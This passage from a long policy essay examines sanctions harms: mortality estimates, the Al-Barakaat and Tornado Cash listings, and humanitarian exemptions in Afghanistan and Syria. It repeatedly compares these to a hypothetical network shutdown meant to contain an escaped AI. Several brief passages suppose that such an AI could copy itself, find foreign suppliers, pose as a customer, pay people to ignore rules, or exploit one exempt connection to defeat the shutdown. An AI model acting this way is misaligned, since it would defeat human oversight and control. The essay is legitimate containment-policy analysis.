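The equation treats sanctions as either present or absent, so a ban on selling weapons to a few army units could count as much as a near-total embargo. Rodríguez and colleagues also tested other indicators and measures of how comprehensive the sanctions were, but their death totals come from the present-or-absent measure.

This matters because an average effect may be wrong for the countries with the most people. The 564,258 deaths are 3.58 per cent of all deaths in countries under unilateral sanctions, so about 15.8 million people a year must have died in those countries from all causes. That is more than a quarter of all deaths in the world, so the countries must include some very populous ones. If the sanctions on one of these were narrow and had almost no effect on health, the method would still attribute many thousands of deaths to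 those sanctions.

The published interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the estimated percentages, not this kind of error. It is calculated on the assumption that the equation is right and that the percentages apply to every sanctioned country, so the true toll could lie outside it. The evidence that sanctions often kill people is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they kill half a million a year.

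### Why Iran shows no clear fall in life expectancy

Iran has been under some of the longest and most extensive sanctions in the world, so a large effect on deaths might be visible there. The GBD 2023 Iran Collaborators (2026) estimate in *Burden of 292 causes of death and life expectancy decomposition in Iran* that life expectancy rose by 12.4 years between 1990 and 2023. It fell from 78.0 years in 2019 to 74.3 in 2020, mainly because of COVID-19, and recovered to 78.8 by 2023. They think sanctions may have worsened the losses from COVID-19.

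In *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, a letter to the same journal, Majdzadeh (2026) points out that Iran's life expectancy shows no clear break when sanctions changed. He concludes that the evidence does not support a large, immediate fall caused by sanctions alone, but he does not think the sanctions were harmless. He cites *Impacts of economic sanctions on population health and health system* (Mohamadi, Kraemer and colleagues, 2024), a study he co-wrote that followed 28 indicators over 20 years. The study found no clear effect on many of the main measures of mortality, but repeated problems with the supply and cost of medicine and with keeping patients in treatment.

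An earlier study of Iran, *Health system performance* by the GBD 2019 Iran Collaborators, linked sanctions to worse health and to deaths from non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease. Different methods can evidently give different results for the same country.

Iran is a weaker objection to the Lancet study than it appears, because in a country with such low mortality, death rates a few per cent higher would probably take less than half a year off life expectancy. Such a loss, building up slowly while medical care was improving, would be hard to see on a graph. Iran does count against the idea that severe sanctions always cause a sudden rise in deaths. Rodríguez and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to this letter or to the one about UN sanctions.

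### What applies to a shutdown lasting days

These percentages can't predict deaths in a short shutdown, for which research on short outages is a better guide. The studies use yearly figures for whole countries, and most of the ways sanctions cause deaths take months or years. In a country of 50 million people where 400,000 die each year, 3.6 per cent of one week's deaths would be about 280. That would be a poor estimate for a week without networks or electricity. The number might be much lower, because lost tax revenue would hardly have begun to affect clinics, or it might be higher, because cutting power can stop medical equipment immediately, which trade sanctions don't do.

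The supply problems are more relevant. Exempting medicine would not help if the companies that deliver it had lost their payment systems. If authorities kept networks closed for months while they searched for hidden copies of the AI, the harm would start to resemble that of sanctions.

Researchers would also struggle to tell deaths caused by the shutdown from deaths caused by the AI's attack. They might still find this easier than with sanctions, because a shutdown has an exact starting time and could affect one district but not the next. They could compare the two districts if officials had recorded which services stopped, where and when.

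Majdzadeh wants officials to monitor medicine shortages, delayed purchases and interrupted treatment under sanctions, because life expectancy changes too late to warn them. In a shutdown, they would need the same information within hours. If a hospital reported that it had two days of insulin left, they would have time to restore its supplier's connection before anyone died.

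## Sanctions on a single company and a single program: Al-Barakaat and Tornado Cash

After the embargo on Iraq, the United Nations moved from restricting whole countries to restricting named people, companies and goods. The aim was to spare the rest of the population, according to the United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017).

The United States also began to sanction specific people and groups because terrorist groups work across borders, and an embargo on one country would mostly miss them. In 1995 President Clinton banned dealings with a list of groups that threatened the Middle East peace process and let the Treasury add their supporters. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the list. Once OFAC adds a person or firm, Americans may not do business with them, and banks must freeze their money.

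A sanctions list that takes effect slowly can warn its targets. In October 1999 the Security Council gave the Taliban 30 days to hand over Osama bin Laden before an asset freeze began. The Taliban and al-Qaeda used the time to move money from British and German banks to Afghanistan, according to the *Al-Barakaat Case Study*, a staff report of the 9/11 Commission.

### How often targeted sanctions work

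The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, the largest study of UN targeted sanctions, involved more than 50 scholars and officials between 2009 and 2016, according to the Global Governance Centre's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases*. An early report, *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions*, describes a database of 56 episodes with more than 280 variables for each. It distinguishes three purposes of sanctions: coercing a target into changing its behaviour, constraining it by cutting off money or goods it needs, and signalling that it has broken an international norm.

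*On target*, by Biersteker and Bergeijk, reports that the sanctions succeeded in coercing a target only 10 per cent of the time, but in constraining or signalling 27 per cent of the time. Arms embargoes did not work on their own, but bans on trade in particular commodities appeared highly effective, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Watson panel evaluates U.N. sanctions* (2013).

Containing an escaped AI would mean constraining it, so 27 per cent is the more relevant figure. That is low for a measure that might have only one chance to work. But the consortium was judging political campaigns that often lasted years, and losing its servers would constrain an AI much more directly than losing a bank account constrains a warlord. The percentages also measure only the effect on the target, not whether targeted sanctions spare everybody else.

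### What Al-Barakaat did for Somalia

Somalia's government collapsed in about 1991, leaving the country without a central bank or a working banking system. Somalis abroad supported their relatives through money transfer companies, the largest of which was Al-Barakaat, founded by Ahmed Nur Ali Jumale. By September 2001 it had more than 180 offices in 40 countries. The UN sent money to its relief operations in Somalia mainly through Al-Barakaat.

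To send $200 to Mogadishu, for example, a worker in Minneapolis would pay the local office, which would message the Mogadishu office, and staff there would pay the worker's family. The Minneapolis office later settled its debts by wiring many customers' money in one sum to an account in the United Arab Emirates. American investigators could see the large sums leaving but not who ultimately received the money.

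Al-Barakaat also ran telephone and internet services. It had 45,000 subscribers and was Somalia's largest employer, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 2001*.

### What closed in November 2001

On 7 November 2001, federal agents entered eight Al-Barakaat offices in five American cities and took everything inside. The Emirates raided four more offices. President Bush announced the action in person and called Jumale a friend and supporter of bin Laden. Two days later the UN added Jumale and his companies to its own sanctions list.

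The United States froze about $1.1 million, and the Treasury said it had also disrupted about $65 million a year in transfers from the United States. Remittances to Somalia from all countries fell by half, according to a UN estimate reported later that month by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Before the closure, they had totaled about $500 million a year, six times the emergency aid the UN was then requesting for the country. A failed harvest had already left some 750,000 people short of food.

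Al-Barakaat next closed its international telephone service throughout Somalia, without a raid on its exchanges, because its British and American partners had stopped dealing with it, according to Pambazuka (2001), an African news site. One partner, a joint venture between AT&T and British Telecom, cut off 25,000 subscribers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Somali banking under scrutiny*. Somalia's only internet company, which was also on the US list, had to close too (BBC News' *US shuts down Somalia internet* (2001)). At the end of the year, the Committee to Protect Journalists could not get through by telephone or email to find out whether two Somali editors had gone ahead with a lawsuit.

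Al-Barakaat's bank in Mogadishu owed depositors $6 million. One of them, a clothes merchant, told The Christian Science Monitor that he had $30,000 there. In Minneapolis, Abdullahi Farah, an American citizen who ran a transfer business that used the network, had about $298,000 of his customers' money in frozen accounts. Many of the customers did not believe his explanation. Another American in the same trade, Garad Nor, was on the list, so nobody in the United States could legally sell him anything. His lawyer said he "couldn't buy a cup of coffee". This lasted five months, until he sued and OFAC gave him a licence to receive living expenses.

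Some of the harm was probably temporary. A UNICEF official expected Somalis to find other companies to carry their money, and The Christian Science Monitor's reporter found a crowd waiting at a competitor, Dahab Shiil. Telephone and internet customers had fewer alternatives. None of these reports shows how long remittances stayed low or whether anyone died as a result, which would have been hard to determine because a drought was under way.

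### What the evidence proved to be

OFAC had to show only that Al-Barakaat's parent company had helped terrorists, not that each office had. It could then identify the branches from telephone lists and a commercial directory and add them to its sanctions list. The United Nations list came to include a refreshment company in Mogadishu.

The case against the parent was also hurried. OFAC's analysts had seen only about half the relevant intelligence and wanted more time. Several FBI offices asked for a 60- or 90-day delay so they could continue their own investigations. But the White House and the Treasury wanted a major listing every four weeks to show that they were serious, and OFAC's managers refused to wait.

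FBI agents later travelled to the Emirates, where the authorities gave them full access to the company's bank records. The agents and their colleagues interviewed 23 people, went through about two million pages, and found no direct evidence of any link between Al-Barakaat and terrorism. The Treasury Secretary had said that $25 million a year went from the company to terrorists, but its total profits were about $700,000 a year.

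OFAC's analysts rejected the FBI's conclusion and pointed to records that nobody had yet translated or examined. The agents had also found large cash withdrawals from a charity official's account that Jumale could not adequately explain. So the allegation has been neither proven nor disproven. But intelligence agencies have since dropped the sources of much of the reporting because they feared those sources had invented it. In Minneapolis, prosecutors charged only one person, a customer accused of minor welfare fraud.

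The listing did little lasting damage to its intended targets. Al-Itihaad Al-Islamiya, the Somali Islamist group that Al-Barakaat had supposedly financed, came under financial pressure but soon found other ways to move money. The 9/11 Commission's staff found no evidence that the closure had hurt al-Qaeda financially. Al-Barakaat moved to new offices and changed its name.

The order against Al-Barakaat named only a group of businesses, but those businesses carried a large part of Somalia's income and most of its contact with the outside world. The effect of such an order on civilians depends on how many people rely on the target and what else they can use. If a government sanctioned a cloud company because an escaped AI was renting its servers, the company's other customers would be in much the same position as Al-Barakaat's subscribers.

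The harm was avoidable, however, even with the listing in place. OFAC can license dealings that a listing would otherwise forbid, as it eventually did for Nor. The main allegations concerned money and weapons, so a licence for the telephone and internet business could have kept Somalia connected while investigators traced the money.

### Tornado Cash, a program that nobody can switch off

Tornado Cash runs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record of payments that thousands of independent computers maintain. Anyone can use this record to follow money from one address to the next. Tornado Cash is a "mixer", which hides the trail by pooling many people's money. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes how it works.

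1. The user's computer picks a secret number and calculates a code from it. The code does not reveal the secret.
2. The user sends the code and a fixed sum, such as one ether (Ethereum's currency), to a pool. All deposits in that pool are the same size, so they look alike.
3. Later, the user submits a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of mathematics showing that the user knows the secret behind one of the deposits, without showing which one.
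4. The program checks the proof and pays one ether to a new address.

If 1,000 people have each put one ether in the pool, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit, but a pool with only one depositor provides no privacy.

The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when somebody sends them a payment or an instruction. At first the developers could change them. In 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least 20 of the contracts immutable, according to the ruling in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024). Nobody, including the developers, can now edit, remove or stop those contracts without changing Ethereum itself.

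This makes Tornado Cash a rare example of sanctions on something that runs without an owner. But it is much simpler than an AI agent, because it does nothing until a user prompts it and cannot make plans or copy itself to another network.

On 8 August 2022, OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. The Treasury said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Its users included the Lazarus Group, North Korean hackers whose thefts help pay for the country's weapons programmes. The listing covered the website and 37 smart contracts. Three months later, OFAC replaced it with one that covered 53 Ethereum addresses.

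### How its use changed

Tornado Cash's code kept running after the sanctions, but most people stopped using it. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that weekly deposits on Ethereum fell from about 1,184 to 307 and weekly withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of about 72 per cent. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that daily deposits fell by about 83 per cent over the first eight weeks.

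Cristodaro and colleagues reported a larger fall of more than 90 per cent within a month on Ethereum and two other blockchains. That figure is probably too high for Ethereum. They give an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week before the listing, but they count only about 202,000 deposits on Ethereum in the whole period to June 2025. Tornado Cash would have reached that total in about a year at that rate.

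The two studies also differ on how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that users withdrew a great deal in August 2022 but later deposited enough that every Ethereum pool except the one for the largest deposits held more than before. Cristodaro and colleagues wrote that the Ethereum pools had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking. But their own deposit and withdrawal totals imply that about 148,000 ether remained in June 2025, which fits better with what Brownworth and colleagues found. Tornado Cash had fewer users after the listing, but people could still use it to hide large sums.

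Use of Tornado Cash fell because people reached its code through companies that could obey the order. The main website went offline. Some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments involving Tornado Cash, and makers of digital wallets disabled access or displayed warnings. Ethermine, a large group of the computers that then processed Ethereum payments, stopped handling Tornado Cash transactions.

Other companies kept handling Tornado Cash payments. Block builders are firms that assemble payments into the batches that Ethereum records, and the share of batches with Tornado Cash payments generally rose after the listing. Some large builders began leaving those payments out after a district court upheld the listing in August 2023. Two builders accounted for over half of the batches that still included them. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the system's resistance to censorship is fragile,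 because a few firms could have made the pools very hard to use.

An escaped AI would also depend on companies that could obey such an order. But unlike Tornado Cash, which could not respond to the order, an AI agent could look for suppliers in other countries, pose as an ordinary customer or pay someone to ignore the rules.

### Lawful users and developers

About a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had links to money laundering, according to figures in Willett's ruling. Much of the rest may have come from people with ordinary reasons for wanting privacy. Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury. One, Tyler Almeida, had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. Another, Kevin Vitale, had started using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency dealings with his home address.

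After the listing, Americans with money in a pool could still withdraw it at any time, but they needed a licence from OFAC to do so legally. The North Korean hackers of the Lazarus Group could ignore that requirement and withdraw theirs. Willett also noted that anyone can send ether to a stranger's address without the stranger's consent, so people could breach sanctions just by receiving it.

Even users who were not bound by American law lost some privacy, because a mixer protects each user less when fewer people use it. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest narrower measures, such as blocking particular addresses or letting users prove that their money is lawful. These might have harmed fewer people, but criminals can create new addresses in seconds.

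Governments also prosecuted Tornado Cash's developers. Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, and American prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in 2023. In 2025 a jury convicted Storm on a money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. A judge has set his retrial on those two charges for April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Punishing the developers cannot stop the pools, because the developers gave up control of them in 2020.

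### Why the appeal court ruled against the Treasury

The six users lost in the district court but won on appeal in November 2024. The listing relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Willett, writing for a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel, reasoned that property must be something a person can own. The immutable pools can't be owned, on this reasoning, because nobody can keep others from using them, as an owner normally can.

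The Treasury replied that its own rules define property to include contracts and services. Willett concluded that immutable smart contracts are neither. A contract needs at least two parties, he reasoned, and an immutable smart contract has nobody behind it to make an agreement. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to whoever puts in a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine's owner can restock it, move it or unplug it. He considered the code a tool that people use to provide a service, rather than a service itself, because it involves no human effort.

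The ruling did not decide whether Tornado Cash as an organisation could be sanctioned, and it did not protect smart contracts that someone can still change. Willett accepted that leaving uncontrollable technology outside the law had disadvantages, but thought Congress should deal with them.

An escaped AI would usually be easier to bring under the 1977 law than Tornado Cash, because it runs on computers that somebody owns and its developer may own the model. The ruling would matter more if an AI spread through a network that nobody controls, like Ethereum. Even then, a government could act against the people and companies serving the AI.

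The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues" (Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*). The Treasury argued that this made the lawsuit pointless, but the users still wanted a judgment (Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*). Semenov stayed on the list (the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*, 2025). Cristodaro and colleagues' weekly figures show no recovery in use in the three months after the delisting. Lifting a restriction does not necessarily bring back the users or companies it drove away.

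### How to get off a list

When OFAC and the UN listed Al-Barakaat, neither had a procedure for removing a name. Farah and Nor's lawyer called OFAC for months without a reply, and nobody told the two men what the evidence against them was. They sued in April 2002. Meanwhile, Sweden was taking up the case of three of its citizens on the list and wanted the Security Council to require the standard of evidence used in criminal trials. The United States urged Council members to oppose this because that standard could have meant removing most of the names.

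The pressure led to a procedure under which OFAC's analysts had to show that each person had helped to finance terrorism. They had no such evidence against the American firms or the Swedes. In August 2002 OFAC removed the firms in Minneapolis and Columbus and two of the three Swedes from its sanctions list. Farah got his customers' money back after signing a statement that he had cut all ties with Al-Barakaat.

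| Target | Listed | Removed | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| American transfer firms (US list) | November 2001 | August 2002 | 9 to 10 months |
| Jumale and 17 Barakaat companies (UN al-Qaeda list) | November 2001 | February 2012 | 10 years and 3 months |
| Tornado Cash (US list) | August 2022 | March 2025 | 2 years and 7 months |

Even the shortest of these periods would be useless to a hospital that a shutdown order had disconnected by mistake.

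European courts forced a larger change. The European Union had copied the UN's list into its own law, which froze the funds of a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, and of a Swedish foundation listed as part of Al-Barakaat. Neither had seen the evidence. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to them. It held that EU courts must protect fundamental rights even when an EU measure carries out a Security Council decision, and that Kadi and the foundation had not received a hearing or an effective review.

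The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The EU sent Kadi and Al-Barakaat a short summary of the reasons for listing them, then listed them again. Kadi went back to court, and in July 2013 the European Court of Justice ruled that the authorities must support at least one of their reasons with adequate evidence, which they had not done in his case. The UN had removed him from its list the year before.

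In December 2009, after the first Kadi judgment, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, questions the person who made the request and reports to the committee that runs the list. At first a single committee member could still block a removal. Since June 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless every committee member votes to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Security Council.

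This seems to have made a difference for Al-Barakaat. The committee reviewed all 17 companies in June 2010 and left them on the list. It removed them on 17 February 2012 after a report from the Ombudsperson, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Deletes One Individual and 17 Entities* (2012). Other parts of the network, including its North American company, had come off the list seven weeks earlier.

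The Ombudsperson cannot make governments hand over secret evidence, however, and handles only one of the UN's sanctions lists. Jumale came off the al-Qaeda list on the same day as his companies, but his assets stayed frozen under separate UN sanctions on Somalia, which the Ombudsperson had no power to review.

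## Humanitarian exemptions in Afghanistan and Syria

A humanitarian exemption can help civilians much sooner than removing a name from a sanctions list. Governments relied heavily on exemptions in Afghanistan, where an armed group under sanctions became the government in 2021, and in Syria after the 2023 earthquakes. In both cases, banks often delayed payments that the exemptions allowed.

### Who must ask whom

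Suppose an American charity wants to send $50,000 to a public hospital in Kabul, and the minister responsible for the hospital is on the US sanctions list. A specific licence would let this charity make this one payment. A general licence is a published rule that lets anyone who meets its terms make a whole class of payments. A standing exemption is part of the sanctions and has no expiry date.

| Exemption | What the charity does before the money moves | Who decides whether the payment is lawful |
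|---|---|---|
| Specific licence | Applies to OFAC and waits for an answer | OFAC, case by case |
| General licence | Checks the published terms, then asks its bank to send the money | The charity and each bank that handles the payment |
| Standing exemption | Checks that it is a kind of organisation the exemption covers, then asks its bank | The charity and each bank that handles the payment |

OFAC's *Provision of Humanitarian Assistance to Afghanistan and Support for the Afghan People* (2022) describes general licences as "self-executing", meaning that a sender who concludes that a payment fits the terms can make it without asking OFAC. This avoids the long waits under Iraq's Oil-for-Food Programme while diplomats approved contracts. But a charity using a general licence has no government decision on the payment to show its bank, so the bank has to judge the payment itself.

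### When the Taliban became the government

The United States had listed the Taliban and the allied Haqqani Network as terrorists but had not sanctioned Afghanistan itself. After the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, people on the list took charge of ministries. Rappler (2022) reported that this impeded ordinary business with Afghan government agencies. A charity could violate the sanctions by paying a customs duty or an electricity bill.

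The country also lost most of its foreign money. The Vibes' *Afghan central bank drained dollar stockpile before Kabul’s fall* (2021) put the frozen reserves at about $9 billion. The freeze left the central bank with only the cash in its vaults. The United States stopped sending banknotes, and the International Monetary Fund withheld almost $500 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *IMF squeezes Taliban by curbing Afghanistan’s access to reserves*. The frozen money included foreign currency that commercial banks had deposited at the central bank. The UN Development Programme's *Afghan Banking and Financial System Situation Report* describes how depositors rushed to withdraw their savings and the central bank limited daily withdrawals.

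Sanctions only partly caused Afghanistan's economic crisis. The Vibes cites a confidential brief for donors, which found that the cash shortage had begun before Kabul fell because the central bank had run down its dollars. The World Bank says the fall in aid sharply reduced demand across the economy. Exemptions that made payments lawful could not replace the lost aid or supply banks with cash.

OFAC widened its exemptions in stages. Its early general licences covered humanitarian aid, food and medicine, and money that families abroad sent home. Steptoe reported that OFAC issued three more on 22 December 2021, for the work of the US government, international organisations and charities. That month, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2615, which exempted humanitarian aid and other support for basic needs from the UN's sanctions on the Taliban.

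On 25 February 2022, more than six months after the Taliban took power, OFAC issued its broadest permission, *General License No. 20*, which allowed all transactions with Afghanistan and its governing institutions, with a few exceptions. People could pay the Taliban taxes, fees, import duties and utility bills, but could not otherwise send them money or supply them with luxury goods. OFAC also said in its guidance that it did not count a payment to an Afghan ministry as a payment to the Taliban. The central bank's reserves stayed blocked. US officials later kept the bank from receiving money from a trust fund that held some of those reserves, according to ProPublica.

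Aid had resumed by 2022, but sanctions and the cash shortage still made it hard to deliver, so the UN bought dollars and flew them in. The US government's Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) counted more than $2.9 billion in shipments in *Cash Shipments to Afghanistan* (2024) and at least $3.8 billion in a later report, *Impact of U.S. Currency Shipments to Afghanistan*. According to SIGAR, donors provided $10.72 billion in aid between August 2021 and 2025, including $3.83 billion from the United States. Sanctions did not stop aid altogether, but these totals don't show how much of it depended on the exemptions, because donors had also suspended and restarted aid for reasons of their own.

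The evidence for some programmes is more direct. Debarre (2024), in *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions*, credits Resolution 2615 with enabling a Red Cross programme that supported 33 hospitals serving 26 million people. Aid groups could also move some money through ordinary banks instead of hawala, an informal network of money brokers, but they still struggled to get international transfers.

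### One exemption for all UN asset freezes

On 9 December 2022, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which applied the same exemption to every UN asset freeze. The exemption permits the payments, goods and services needed for humanitarian aid or to support basic human needs. It also covers future asset freezes unless the Council explicitly decides otherwise, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption* (2022). The Council asked aid groups to make reasonable efforts to keep benefits from reaching people on the sanctions lists, and asked the UN's relief coordinator to brief the sanctions committees every year.

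The exemption covers only the UN, certain international organisations, and charities that receive government funding and take part in UN relief plans, along with their staff and partners. The representative of the United Arab Emirates warned that this might leave out some genuine aid groups. The exemption also applies only to asset freezes, so it does not permit exports that other UN sanctions forbid. It does not change the sanctions that individual governments impose.

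Fourteen of the Council's 15 members voted for the resolution. India abstained, saying that terrorist groups in its region had posed as charities to raise money and recruit fighters. Because of such concerns, the Council at first applied the exemption to its al-Qaeda and Islamic State sanctions list for only two years. In December 2024 it removed the time limit by unanimously adopting Resolution 2761. Russia had wanted another two-year limit and stronger wording about diversion of aid, according to Security Council Report (2024). The compromise made the exemption indefinite but mentioned reported abuse of non-profit organisations.

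Other authorities adopted similar exemptions. The United States issued general licences for most of its sanctions programmes in December 2022. By late 2024 the European Union had exemptions in 34 of its 41 sanctions regimes, and 31 of them used the resolution's exact wording. Shared wording can spare banks from comparing different definitions of humanitarian aid.

Debarre's evaluation for the International Peace Institute, a research organisation, is the most detailed study of the resolution's effects. Aid groups told her that after the resolution, banks investigated fewer of their payments and more companies were willing to work with aid groups. In Yemen, one group found it easier to hire medicine suppliers and transporters. Another group got a blocked payment released by explaining the exemptions to the bank's head of compliance.

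The best-known figures come from the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation. Banks investigated 40 per cent fewer of its payments in the months after the resolution, but by November 2023 it reported that such obstacles had risen by 300 per cent. If both figures measure the same thing and the increase is from the lower level, banks were investigating 2.4 times as many payments as before the resolution. *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, links the rise to new outbreaks of conflict and to misinformation after the attacks on Israel in October 2023.

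This evidence is useful but weak. Most of it comes from interviews with aid groups, which wanted the Council to extend the exemption. The Irish government, which had helped lead the negotiations on the resolution, paid for Debarre's study. Nobody appears to have compared payments that the exemption covered with similar payments that it did not. The evidence suggests that the exemption helped in particular cases, but a permanent rule was not enough to keep banks cooperating when a war made them nervous.

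### Syria after the earthquakes

Earthquakes struck Turkey and Syria on 6 February 2023. Three days later, OFAC issued General License 23, which for 180 days allowed most earthquake relief that US sanctions on Syria would otherwise have forbidden. Resolution 2664 was already in force, but the main sanctions on the Syrian government came from the United States and the European Union. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the response to the earthquakes exposed some of the resolution's limits.

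Payments remained slow. Jaeger's *Overcoming derisking of humanitarian payment channels to regions impacted by sanctions* cites a finding that 32 per cent of payments to Syria in 2023 took three to ten months longer than they should have. A charity that asked its bank to send money in March could still have been waiting when the earthquake licence expired in August. Banks may also have been reluctant to change their procedures for a licence that would expire so soon.

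One aid group told Think Global Health that banks investigated 48 per cent more of its transfers to Syria in 2024 than in 2023. Banks blocked 93 transfers in December 2024 alone. President Bashar al-Assad's government fell that month to forces led by a group on the UN's al-Qaeda list, which may have made banks more cautious. As in Afghanistan, sanctions on an armed group now affected the country's new rulers.

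The European Union lifted its economic sanctions on Syria in May 2025, and the United States ended its main sanctions programme at the end of June. Banks did not return at once. As governments began lifting sanctions, a Syrian health official described spending two months trying to buy a dialysis machine for a children's hospital in Damascus. The ministry had a supplier and a contract but could not pay. In a survey in late 2025, one American non-profit said access to banking in Syria had slightly improved, while another had been paying for its work there with money from donors outside the United States. These two responses do not show how quickly payments recovered across the country.

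### Why banks refuse lawful payments

A bank usually earns little from a charity's transfer but could face a large fine if the money reached someone on a sanctions list. Suppose the bank makes $50 on each transfer, and one transfer in 100,000 leads to a fine of $10 million. The expected cost of fines is $100 per transfer, so the bank loses $50 on average even though nearly all the payments are lawful. It also pays staff to check them. As the aid group in Syria complained, a $50 transfer can get as much scrutiny as one for $1 million, which makes small payments especially unattractive to banks.

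The rules are also hard to understand. Harvard Law School's PILAC (2023) called the obligations under Resolution 2664 "notably complex". A bank can be liable under US sanctions law for a violation it did not intend, so it may be liable even for an honest mistake about an exemption.

The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main reason banks turned such customers away. The Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profits, disputes that this is the root cause. In its survey of 11 banks, payment companies and funders, seven named compliance costs as a main challenge and six named penalties, but only two named profitability. These answers are compatible with the Treasury's view, because compliance costs and fines make the transfers unprofitable. Several respondents also said that bank examiners were stricter than the official guidance. Banks can also be fined under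 anti-money-laundering rules, which sanctions exemptions do not change.

Several banks may have to accept the same payment. A charity's bank often relies on correspondent banks, which pass money between banks that have no direct relationship. If a payment went through four banks and each independently stopped one in ten such payments, about a third would fail. One non-profit in the survey said that banks in New York sent back its dollar transfers. The charity has no contract with these banks and may not know whom to ask for an explanation.

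Jaeger's policy brief draws on discussions with 15 international financial institutions. They reported that charities, local banks and even regulators sometimes did not know an exemption existed. It was also sometimes unclear which government agency had to confirm that a payment was allowed, or in what order to approach several. The institutions recommended a single office for such questions and regular meetings of regulators, banks and aid groups. A hospital cut off by an AI shutdown order would need a similar office that could answer within minutes.

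### What aid groups say in surveys

The Charity & Security Network also surveyed 20 American non-profits in November and December 2025. Since 2016, 15 of them had had wire transfers delayed or rejected, and seven had had accounts closed or money frozen. Only three said their access to banking had improved because of the general licences and guidance that followed Resolution 2664. Seven had noticed no change, and ten were unsure. The sample is small, and non-profits with banking problems may have been more likely to reply, but the results suggest that an exemption should not be judged by its wording alone.

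Muslim charities seem to have particular difficulty getting banking services. The Devex news article *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report* (Merrick, 2025) describes a study in which 42 per cent of Muslim-led charities had lost all banking services and 68 per cent had struggled to open accounts. One aid worker in the Middle East said unpaid local suppliers had come to the charity's offices and demanded money at gunpoint.

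Some aid groups respond to overcompliance by banks by carrying cash or using hawala, which are harder for authorities to trace than bank transfers. Overcompliance can therefore make it easier for money to reach the people the sanctions target. Other groups avoid places under sanctions. The Stimson Center reports that many pull out altogether because they lack the money or expertise to deal with the rules.

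### How much aid reaches the target

Some people worry that a group under sanctions can tax, steal or redirect aid allowed by exemptions. Debarre separates diversion, in which aid never reaches the intended recipients, from incidental benefits, such as taxes an aid group must pay to work in an area. She wrote that by late 2024 there was no reported evidence that Resolution 2664 had led to diversion or to a significant increase in incidental benefits. An American diplomat told the Security Council that December that the United States had seen "no concrete evidence of significant aid diversion" to people under sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2761 (2024), Security Council Approves Continued Humanitarian Exemption* (2024).

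The absence of reports is not strong evidence that little was diverted. Debarre describes an earlier culture of "don't ask, don't tell" among aid groups. These groups may be more open now that the exemption protects them, but they could still lose their funding if they admit that aid was diverted.

The evidence is better for Afghanistan, and it shows that the Taliban did benefit. SIGAR found that 38 of 65 organisations carrying out American aid programmes had paid the Taliban government at least $10.9 million since August 2021, about $10.4 million of it in tax (Daryo, 2024). The total was roughly 0.4 per cent of the $2.6 billion in American aid that ProPublica counted over a similar period. The true share was probably higher, because SIGAR had no figures for UN agencies, which had received $1.6 billion of American money. But OFAC's licences expressly permitted taxes and fees of this kind,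 so most of these payments were a known consequence of the exemption rather than a breach of it.

The dollars that the UN flew in may have helped the Taliban more. UN staff deposited the cash in a private Afghan bank, and aid groups drew on it. Private banks often exchanged dollars for local currency at the central bank, which the Taliban controlled (Amu TV). The central bank gave up local currency of equal value, but it gained dollars, which it badly needed and could not print. SIGAR found that the shipments stabilised the economy as well as benefiting the Taliban. Ordinary Afghans would probably have suffered if the UN had stopped the shipments to deny the Taliban that benefit.

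SIGAR went further in 2025 and reported allegations that the Taliban had colluded with senior UN officials to divert aid. A State Department official told Semafor that the "turning point" in the decision to end American aid was a growing awareness that the Taliban welcomed it. The department cancelled most of its aid to Afghanistan that year. Civilians can therefore lose the benefits of an exemption if the government that granted it comes to believe that too much aid is being diverted, so even aid groups that think little is diverted have a reason to measure the amount.

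A small leak through an exemption could matter more in an AI shutdown than under sanctions. If the Taliban receive one per cent of the money spent on aid, they have only slightly more to spend, but an escaped AI that can use one exempt connection out of a hundred may be able to copy itself elsewhere and defeat the whole shutdown.

### Which features of exemptions work

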